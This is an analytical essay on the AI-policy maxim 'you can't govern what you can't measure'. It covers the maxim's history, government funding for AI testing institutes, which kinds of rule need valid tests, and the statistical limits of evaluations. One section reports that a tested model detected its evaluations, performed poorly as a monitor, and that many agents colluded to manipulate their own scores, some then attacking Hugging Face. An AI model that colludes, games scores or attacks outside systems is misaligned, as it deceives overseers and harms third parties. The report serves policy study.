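# "You can't govern what you can't measure": the case for AI evaluation science and its critics

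## Where does the maxim come from, and what has it been used to fund?

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, the saying "You can't govern what you can't measure" means that governments cannot govern AI, or cannot govern it well, until someone can measure what AI systems can do and what risks they bring. This measurement-first maxim is partly a theory of how regulation works. People also very often use it to open requests for public money, both for government institutes that test new AI models and for research into how to test them.

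*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) puts it as "We cannot govern what we cannot measure." The paper reports on a workshop at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where more than 40 people from government, universities, civil society and industry discussed AI agents in October 2025. These are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Tabassi and colleagues judged that many existing tests fit such systems badly, and they called solving this a "foundational prerequisite for credible governance". Hardly anyone denies that measurement helps a regulator, but "prerequisite" makes the stronger claim that it has to come first. Whether that claim is right affects what governments fund and what they postpone.

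### Evaluations, benchmarks and measurement science

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot makes it easier for amateurs to plan a laboratory procedure. They might give one group the chatbot and another group only a search engine, then compare the plans. The difference is the chatbot's "uplift". In November 2026 the US government's AI testing centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

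A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s, is among the simplest. Its score is the share of digits that a program reads correctly.

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure validly and repeatably, with the uncertainty stated. If a model solves 80 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, and those tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04. The model's real success rate could then plausibly lie anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent, and a rival that solved 84 tasks may be no better. A metrologist would report that range along with the score, and would also ask about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the concept it is said to measure. A program that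 reads the digits in MNIST well may be hopeless at reading a letter, so it would be a mistake to call MNIST a test of "reading".

### The argument in steps

People who repeat the maxim seldom set out the whole argument. Pieced together from Tabassi and colleagues and from the funding appeals described below, it runs roughly like this:

1. Governing AI means making decisions, such as whether a company may release a model, which safeguards the model needs, and who answers for a failure.
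2. Officials need evidence about what the system does, or their rules are guesswork.
3. The evidence has to let them compare one system with another, and outsiders have to be able to reproduce it. In other words, it has to be measurement.
4. Present methods cannot supply such measurements for the most advanced systems.
5. Credible governance therefore depends on better methods.
6. Companies will not develop those methods well enough by themselves. Everyone gains from a common yardstick, so each firm would rather somebody else paid for it, and the public has little reason to trust a yardstick made by the seller.
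7. Governments should therefore fund measurement science.

Few people dispute that governance needs evidence, but it is less clear that the evidence must be measurement. Accident reports, inspectors' visits and engineers' testimony are all evidence, though a metrologist would not call any of them measurements. "Depends on" is also ambiguous. It can mean that rules will be better once good tests exist, or that there is no point in writing rules before then. Both readings support the request for money, which may be why advocates feel no pressure to choose between them. Someone could also reject the maxim and still support public funding for test methods, which might deserve it simply because they are useful.

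A budget request depends heavily on the claim that companies will spend too little on shared measurement, yet this claim gets the least attention. Tabassi and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they describe evaluation as expensive and doubt that grants alone can sustain the independent organisations that do it.

### A saying without an author

The maxim adapts an older one, "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it," which American managers already treated as a commonplace in the early 1980s. *"What gets measured gets managed"*, Popik's collection of early printed uses, quotes an Oregon newspaper of 22 August 1982 in which Jim Riggs, the founder of a university productivity centre, uses the saying to promote his offer to help local businesses build a "measurement system".

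Later writers attributed the maxim to more famous people, including W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry. Deming did write the words, but in a sentence that rejects them. The passage, which the Deming Institute locates on page 26 of *The New Economics*, begins "It is wrong to suppose that" and ends by calling the idea "a costly myth". *Myth*, Hunter's article for the same institute, explains that people came to credit Deming with the opposite of his view by quoting only the middle of the passage.

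The maxim is also often credited to the management writer Peter Drucker. Zak, in *Measurement Myopia*, admits to attributing the line to Drucker at a conference, where Zach First of the Drucker Institute explained that Drucker never said it. Drucker did think that work requires "the measurement of results", but in 1990 he also told a client that a manager's first job is to build relationships and mutual confidence, and that this "cannot be measured or easily defined". None of the attributions to Drucker that Popik collected cites anything Drucker wrote. Lockwood, in *Operational performance*, reports that others have credited Robert Kaplan, David Norton and David Garvin, which suggests that nobody knows who coined the maxim.

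People often trace the maxim to two earlier texts. In one, an 1883 lecture to the Institution of Civil Engineers, the physicist Lord Kelvin said that when you cannot express a thing in numbers, your knowledge of it is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". Today in Science History's *Measure … and express in numbers* gives the passage in full. Kelvin was introducing the subject of electrical units and speaking of physical science, and his remark was about knowledge rather than control. He also allowed that unmeasured knowledge "may be the beginning of knowledge", and officials often act on knowledge of that kind.

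The second text is V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"* names it as the probable origin of the saying, but its only evidence is that the two share a subject. Ridgway accepted that numerical measures are useful but, contrary to the saying, warned against relying on them indiscriminately. In one of the cases that the accounting professor James Martin summarises, a public employment service judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers hurried, and very few applicants got jobs. Economists later called this kind of failure, in which a measure loses its value once people aim at it, Goodhart's law.

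According to Project Syndicate's *The Metric God That Failed*, the business writer Tom Peters popularised a similar saying, "What gets measured gets done", in 1986, taking it from the organisational theorist Mason Haire. People confuse the two sayings, but Haire's means that measuring something draws effort towards it, not that unmeasured things can't be managed.

In *If You Can't Measure It, You'd Better Manage It* (2015), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg calls the saying "sheer nonsense" and asks whether a firm should get rid of its culture, or of every novel product, because it has no good measure of either. He advises measuring what you can, taking the rest seriously, and managing both.

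When the maxim reached AI policy, its reputation came from people who had been wrongly credited with it, two of whom disagreed with it. It could still be true, but it has to be judged on the argument alone.

### What changes when "manage" becomes "govern"

A manager controls the thing being measured. Someone who runs a warehouse can order a stock count, walk the aisles if the count looks odd, and rearrange the shelves that afternoon. A regulator of AI companies starts without this access or control. The companies hold the models, know far more about them than any official does, and have a stake in the test results, because a good score helps sales and a bad one may delay a release.

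In one respect this strengthens the case for measurement. Mintzberg tells of a senior British civil servant who was asked why the department measured so much and replied, "What else can we do when we don't know what's going on?" Mintzberg recommends going to look and then using judgement. That is sound advice for a manager, but it is much harder for an outsider to follow, particularly while companies and governments still argue over who gets access to the models. Regulators must also justify their decisions to people who wanted the opposite, and a test that others can repeat is a better justification than an official's impression.

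Replacing "manage" with "govern" weakens the case in other respects. The party being measured now has a motive to influence the number, and often the means to do so. And while a manager who waits for a good metric risks the firm's own money, a regulator who waits leaves the risk with the public, which had no say in the delay. So Deming's and Mintzberg's objections do not settle the matter for AI, and neither does the saying's popularity among managers.

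### Anthropic's proposal for NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, was the natural American home for AI measurement. For more than a century it has maintained the standards that let buyers and sellers agree on a kilogram or a volt. It also had experience with AI. The MNIST dataset grew out of its handwriting databases, it had long tested face recognition software from competing vendors, and it wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, which the House Science Committee (2026) describes as a voluntary aid for organisations that want to manage AI risks. NIST does not license products or fine companies. That probably made it easier to fund, because politicians who disagreed about regulating AI could still agree that it should be measured.

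On 20 April 2023 the AI company Anthropic used the maxim to ask Congress for $15 million more for NIST's AI programmes than they had received in fiscal 2023. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) states it mildly, as "it's hard to manage what you can't measure", and more strictly when it calls the ability to quantify AI's capabilities and risks "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". NIST had itself requested $5 million of the increase, so Anthropic was proposing $10 million more than the agency had asked for. NIST would spend the money on standardising measurement techniques across the field and on testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems.

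Anthropic's reasons were that AI systems were improving fast, that some of their abilities and risks emerged abruptly or came to light only after release, that the field had no agreed way to assess those risks, and that NIST's funding for AI had stagnated. It said better tests would let regulators check systems against safety thresholds, give the public an independent source to trust, and create a market for certification. Others were then calling for a new federal agency, mandatory rules, or a pause in AI development, and Anthropic presented its proposal as simpler and "shovel ready".

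Rules on AI would bind Anthropic, and a sceptic will notice that the first step it recommended binds nobody. Anthropic partly answered that worry by writing that measurement was no "panacea" and recommending a "portfolio approach" that included audits and legislation. It also did not ask lawmakers to delay anything. But the portfolio approach fits badly with the post's treatment of testing as a prerequisite for regulation, because the other tools in a portfolio could go ahead without testing. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, had already made a similar proposal in 2021, that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI.

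### What governments paid for, and why

The maxim is hard to find in the later appropriations. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions for AI, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for research and measurement science and allow "up to" $10 million of that to go to the US centre, the body inside NIST that tests leading AI models. Congress therefore protected NIST's general AI research but set no minimum for the centre.

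The leaders of the two appropriations committees explained the bill in other terms. Senator Susan Collins spoke of American competitiveness, and Representative Tom Cole listed investment in AI under national security, alongside countering China's spending on research. In the statements that Federal Budget IQ reproduces, neither mentioned a need to measure AI to govern it.

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 shows the same separation more sharply, because an administration with little interest in regulating AI proposed to more than double the budget for testing it. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the White House wanted to cut NIST's budget from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding local projects added by members of Congress, while raising the US centre's from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The increase was meant to speed up innovation and promote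 "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", aims which Gates and Szakal take from the President's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre would also test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse leading Chinese models.

By mid-June 2026 the House had marked up the request, putting NIST's total at $1,025.2 million, again without the local projects, but the two chambers had yet to reconcile their versions. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

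Advocates had meanwhile adapted their pitch. On 21 April 2026, three days before the Brookings brief appeared, 26 organisations wrote to the House appropriators asking for more money than the year before. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list, which also included two hosts of the Brookings workshop, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. ARI (2026) and its co-signatories never used the maxim, though they came near it once, when they called standards, test methods and objective evaluation techniques "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework". Otherwise they wrote mainly about America's technological edge, with public trust and safety as supporting reasons. Appropriators had just justified one budget by competitiveness, so it made sense to offer them the same reason for the next, and the letter is therefore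 weak evidence of what the signatories themselves care about most.

Britain comes closer to the maxim. ABC News puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the money by the need to understand AI's capabilities and risks through testing, and to develop technical standards "to ensure risks are mitigated". This includes most of the maxim's argument, but not the claim that rules must wait. Measurement seems to be a means to security here, however. The Treasury listed the funding under "AI Security", next to a biosecurity laboratory and new cyber defences, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against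 AI risks* reports it alongside recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

The bodies that do this work have changed their names repeatedly.

| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), autumn 2026 |
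| UK AISI | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
| The international network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 |

All of them have dropped the word "safety". When the US centre did so, Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* reported that its new aim was to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. The centre's latest name is part of a wider change in vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced "super intelligence" as the official term, and NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* carries a notice that the agency is revising its communications to match. The division still says its job is to strengthen trust through measurement science, testing and standards.

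Only the international network put "measurement" in its name. At its launch, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), nine countries and the European Commission, described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, they adopted the name that includes "measurement" and made Britain the coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members may also have chosen "measurement" because governments with very different views on AI safety could all accept it.

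British officials justify the network's work more by its value to customers than by its value to regulators. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who called trust in AI "critical" and linked shared evaluation to realizing the technology's benefits. After a later meeting in Seoul, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* repeated that trust and adoption both depend on understanding why AI systems behave as they do. On that view, people need measurements before they will rely on AI, so there would be a case for funding them even if no government ever regulated it.

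## Does governing AI require measuring it first?

One claim is that governments can't govern AI at all without measurement. Another is that measurement only makes rules better. A third, between these two, is that some kinds of rule need measurement while others work without it.

How plausible each claim sounds depends on what counts as measuring. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) define measurement as "gathering information that reduces our (expected) uncertainty about something", and monitoring as repeating such measurements to detect changes. On that definition, reading a customer's complaint or a leaked memo is measurement. It is then almost impossible to govern anything without measuring it, because the word covers everything an official could learn. People who ask for money for AI testing want valid tests of the systems themselves,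 which is a narrower kind of measurement. The strict version of the maxim is interesting only if it refers to tests of that kind.

### Which rules need a test?

Some bans on AI can be enforced without measuring how well a system works. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from building face recognition databases by scraping pictures of faces indiscriminately from the internet. To enforce this, an inspector has to show that a company scraped the pictures, but not how well the resulting system recognises people. But the same article also bans AI that manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce that without some evidence of the system's effects.

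Liability law applies after harm has occurred. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, usually with the help of experts. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect, or the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that the defect exists. When good measurements are missing, the directive therefore makes the company bear more of the uncertainty.

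Incident reporting needs even less measurement. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A company can comply as long as it notices the incident and is willing to admit it. Whistleblower protection also requires little measurement. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities of a serious danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't need a validated test to show it.

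Thresholds on training compute, the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model, do involve numbers. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ at which SB 53 begins to apply.

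An official can check how much compute was used to train a model without running it. But compute is a rather loose proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of compute, so over time a fixed threshold tends to miss models it was meant to cover.

The maxim fits capability thresholds best. These rules require a developer to apply a particular safeguard if its model has a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. If the test misses the ability, the developer never has to apply the safeguard, and if the test exaggerates it, the developer pays for unnecessary protection. Rules that set a minimum standard of performance, such as a maximum gap in accuracy between demographic groups, have the same problem. Whittlestone and Clark add that developers keep updating their systems, so a single test at the time of approval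 would not be enough.

| Kind of rule | What officials have to establish | Does it need a valid test of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a practice | That a company did the banned thing | Usually not, unless the ban turns on the system's effects |
| Liability | That a defect caused damage | Not in advance, though experts may test the system later |
| Incident reporting | That an incident happened and the company kept quiet | No |
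| Whistleblower protection | That an employee had good reason to speak and suffered for it | No |
| Compute threshold | How much arithmetic the training took | No, but it needs an honest count |
| Capability threshold | That the model can do the dangerous thing | Yes |

Governments can therefore govern AI without measuring it, and they already do. But some rules do need measurement, and this matters more than the table suggests, because liability and incident reports come too late when a harm can't be undone. To prevent such harm, governments have to act before a model is released. They could do so without any test, for instance by banning all training runs above a certain size, but that would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. Good tests let governments tell the two apart, so a cautious government with worse tests has to forbid more.

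### The advocates' best case

Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark pointed out that governments routinely use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly by calling experts together. They thought this was too slow and haphazard, and wanted officials to track which abilities were improving, where companies were using them and what harm resulted. They expected such tracking to speed up regulation and let governments intervene earlier and with a lighter touch.

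Measurement can also change behaviour without regulation. Whittlestone and Clark cite Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that found commercial systems for analysing faces performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. A year later, NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found significant demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such audits continuously and publish rankings, so that companies would compete to do well in them.

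They also predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would exploit the gap to release products whose harms fell on other people. Releases would take policymakers by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The private sector would fund its own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests.

Later events don't test these predictions cleanly, because governments did build some capacity. Even so, the surprises continued. In November 2026 the British government, which has one of the largest AI testing bodies in the world, described progress as "much faster than anyone expected" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The worry about private control looks better founded. In a parliamentary hearing that month, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had "redacted a lot of the evidence" that an outside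 evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Advocates also cite historical examples. Infrared imaging made methane leaks from oil and gas sites visible from space, and operators now repair many large leaks within days. Fuel-economy standards depend on the chassis dynamometer, rollers that let a car be tested in a laboratory under repeatable conditions. Emissions trading requires measuring emissions. Genetic sequencing of bacteria lets food inspectors trace an outbreak to its source and recall the right product. In each case, they argue, a technical advance in measurement made governing possible.

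In two of these cases, it is less clear that measurement came before law. When Congress created American fuel-economy standards in 1975, it told the Environmental Protection Agency to use its existing test procedures, so the test came before that law. But the agency had those procedures because earlier laws had required it to limit exhaust pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had required cuts of about 90 per cent in some pollutants before carmakers knew how to achieve them.

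In 1990, Congress capped sulphur dioxide from American power stations under an emissions trading scheme, and the same statute required the stations to install continuous monitors. Direct measurement isn't always necessary, either. In the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, most plants calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel they burn, because the fuel's carbon content largely determines how much they emit. Training compute is probably AI's closest equivalent to fuel, but no comparable scientific law connects it to danger. AI is therefore harder to govern without direct measurement than carbon is, which is a better argument for funding measurement science than the claim that measurement always comes first.

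### When "measure first" becomes "regulate later"

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and would first build the capacity to test models, asking how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

Ministers were still making a version of this argument two and a half years later, under a different government. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that UK AISI's role was to build evidence to inform decisions. In a Commons exchange the next month, reproduced by Westminster Brief, another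 MP said relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient. The minister pointed to existing rules on AI use and to new powers over chatbots. Neither answer included a date or a finding that would trigger a law on the most advanced models.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize this pattern in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but they argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to document. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Such calls are hard to oppose because they sound responsible and there is always another study to do. Unlike tobacco, AI changes every few months, so evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

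Competition between countries and lobbying by companies may explain Britain's delay better than measuring does, since the United States spent much less on testing and did not pass a comprehensive federal AI law either. The EU passed its AI Act while test methods were still immature. The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such standards existed when it passed, so the requirement gave companies and standards bodies a legal reason to produce some.

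The reply to the delay objection is that governments can design policies to produce evidence. They can require developers to disclose test results and safety practices to the public, set up a database of harmful incidents, and protect outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since companies' terms of service often forbid this. They can also agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about how likely that evidence is to appear can still support such a rule.

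Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell would accept most of this. They propose that governments start with rules that help them find and study risks, and they list fifteen goals for doing so. The remaining dispute is over who loses out while the evidence is missing. A developer has little reason to pay for tests that might reveal danger if the government must prove danger before it can act, but a strong reason to pay for them if it must show that its own product is safe. American drug law shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers in 1962, when Congress required them to prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. Controlled trials already existed, but the law made them a routine part of selling a medicine.

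The same rule could backfire in AI. A developer who must produce a convincing safety test before selling a model will produce one that convinces, whether or not it is valid. And even with an agreement in advance on what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous, someone still has to detect the danger, which raises the same problems as capability thresholds.

### Measuring AI also takes power

Whittlestone and Clark imagined officials testing what any customer could buy, and did not ask for privileged access to companies' models. The institutes that governments later built want to see models before release, which requires either the developer's consent or a legal right.

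UK AISI depends on companies sharing their models voluntarily. It has no power to compel them, and giving it that power would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The White House later reversed its request, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

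A pre-release test is worth much less once the model has been released. The White House was not the only obstacle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. UK AISI's technical skill stayed the same throughout and did not affect whether it could do the tests.

The US centre's independence is in doubt. It stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. ABC News later reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre fired one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. Critics fear that the administration could alter or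 mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money, and both groups could be right.

The centre still publishes on how to test models, as in November's draft guide to uplift studies, but it no longer publishes the results of its own tests. ABC News compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data and sets national standards. That system depends on the agency's legal mandate and public results as well as its dummies and sensors.

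All this suggests that the maxim has the order at least partly backwards, because some governing has to come before the measurement. Someone has to decide that testers may see the models, that companies can't veto the results and that the public will learn them.

### What the British letter changed

On 29 November 2026 the directors of UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham had the letter published the next day.

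Some of their evidence came from tests. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of UK AISI's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. When the testers used the same model to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of the known violations, and 51 per cent when they also showed it the other model's written reasoning. Officials could hardly have guessed without an experiment that the model would miss more violations when given more information.

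Much of the rest came from companies' own reports and from an incident in July. Anthropic told UK AISI that AI now leads 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs nearly six working days' worth of AI work per day. Both figures depend on how the company defines "leading" or a day's work. The July incident was the most alarming item. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

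Burnham responded within a day by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and calling for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He proposed letting independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. When asked what had prompted these steps, he cited UK AISI, but also his conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. The only statistic he gave the committee was that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

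The test results alone are therefore unlikely to have changed anything. They probably gave Burnham confidence that the companies' warnings were more than marketing, which only an independent tester could have done. But he acted while his own experts were telling him how little they could measure. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham treated that kind of ignorance as a reason to start negotiating limits, whereas Sunak had seen it as a reason to hold off on legislation.

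The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked the companies to be transparent and was offering them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He announced no new duty for developers to let the institute test their models.

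## How good are today's AI measurements, and who decides what they measure?

Like UK AISI, the US centre admits how little it can measure. Its staff have published a list of open problems in AI measurement that covers most of what a regulator would want from a test. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurements are valid.

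### What a rule needs from a test

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can help an amateur make a chemical weapon. To apply it, an official needs a test with construct validity, which here means that it measures practical help with making the weapon rather than general knowledge of chemistry. The official also needs to know how far off the result might be, and needs a baseline for comparison, because a model that helps no more than a search engine adds little danger. Finally, the result has to predict what will happen once the public uses the model.

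Keller and colleagues list unsolved questions under all of these headings. Their example of weak validity is describing a model as good at "mathematical reasoning" because it answers maths problems accurately. They complain that some reports omit error bars and many evaluations have no human or other non-AI baseline. They also ask how to tell a system's worst performance from its average, which matters a great deal for safety, and how well pre-release tests predict what happens afterwards.

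A test that looks sensible can still be a bad predictor of what happens in use. Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial of language models from 2024 with 1,298 people. On their own, the models identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of the test cases. People who worked through the same cases with the models' help did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than a control group without the models. A regulator who had seen only the models' own scores would have expected people to do much better with their help. Newer models may be easier to use.

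### How much a score can settle

If the safeguards apply to models that can do at least 75 per cent of some class of dangerous tasks, a model that solves 80 out of 100 independent test items may seem to qualify. But the 95 per cent margin of error on that score, 1.96 standard errors, is about 8 points, so the official can't reliably place the model above the threshold. A model whose true success rate was exactly 75 per cent would score 80 or more about 15 per cent of the time.

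More items would help, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Getting it down to 2 points takes about 1,540 items, the solution for n in 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.02. That number is practical for multiple-choice questions but much harder to reach if each item is a long task that an expert has to design and grade.

The items also have to be independent. If the 100 items are 20 problems, each worded five ways, and the model gets all five wordings of a problem right or all five wrong, the test has only 20 independent items and the margin of error grows to about 18 points.

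A perfect record can be misleading too. Suppose testers ask a model for dangerous instructions in 300 independent trials, and it refuses every time. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing all 300 requests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with that failure rate. At that rate, the model would comply with about 10,000 of every million such requests. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the figure would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for unusual requests that work.

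Neither calculation helps if the test measures the wrong thing. Both deal with random error, which shrinks as testers add questions. A multiple-choice chemistry exam with 1,540 questions would measure very precisely how well a model answers chemistry questions. But it might provide almost no evidence about whether an amateur with that model could make a weapon in a garage, even with another 10,000 questions.

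### What reviewers have found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), the largest review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, suggests that many of them fall short on both counts. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so most gave readers no way to tell whether one model had beaten another by more than luck. Bean and colleagues warn that weak links between tasks and the concepts they are supposed to measure can mislead policymakers as well as researchers. In a checklist, they ask benchmark designers to define the concept, choose tasks that represent it, and justify the claim that the two match.

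The review covered published research. Companies and governments also run unpublished tests, which may be better, but outsiders usually can't check.

Agents are harder to measure than chatbots because they can act differently each time they attempt the same task. Tabassi and colleagues point out that a single accuracy score doesn't show this variation. One agent might score 80 per cent because it always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, while another completes each of the 100 tasks four times out of five. A company could reasonably give the first agent those 80 tasks. The second would complete five tasks in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

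The workshop participants behind the Brookings brief also worried about tests that end too soon. Most benchmarks took minutes or hours, but an agent that works longer can build on its own early mistakes. Scores can also rise because a developer uses more computing power on each answer, which makes comparisons unfair unless the tester reports how much was used. Tabassi and colleagues recommend trials in realistic settings and continued monitoring after release.

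Monitoring AI systems in use has problems too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report published in March, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to monitor. One called the recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers, and that companies often can't see how customers use their models.

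Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples, so their report can't show how often monitoring misses something serious. But the opinions came from people who build, use and test AI systems, and who had little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

### When a company measures its own risk

The most consequential measurements are probably those that developers use to decide whether their own models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument combines test results with judgements. For instance, Anthropic considers undetected severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

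A reader could take those phrases to mean a 5 per cent chance of hidden misalignment and a 60 per cent chance that safeguards would contain it, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of uncontained misalignment. Another could read them as 1 per cent and 70 per cent, which leaves 0.3 per cent. Both readings are reasonable, but the first implies almost seven times the risk of the second. Honest words are better than made-up decimals, but words this vague are hard to compare with a threshold.

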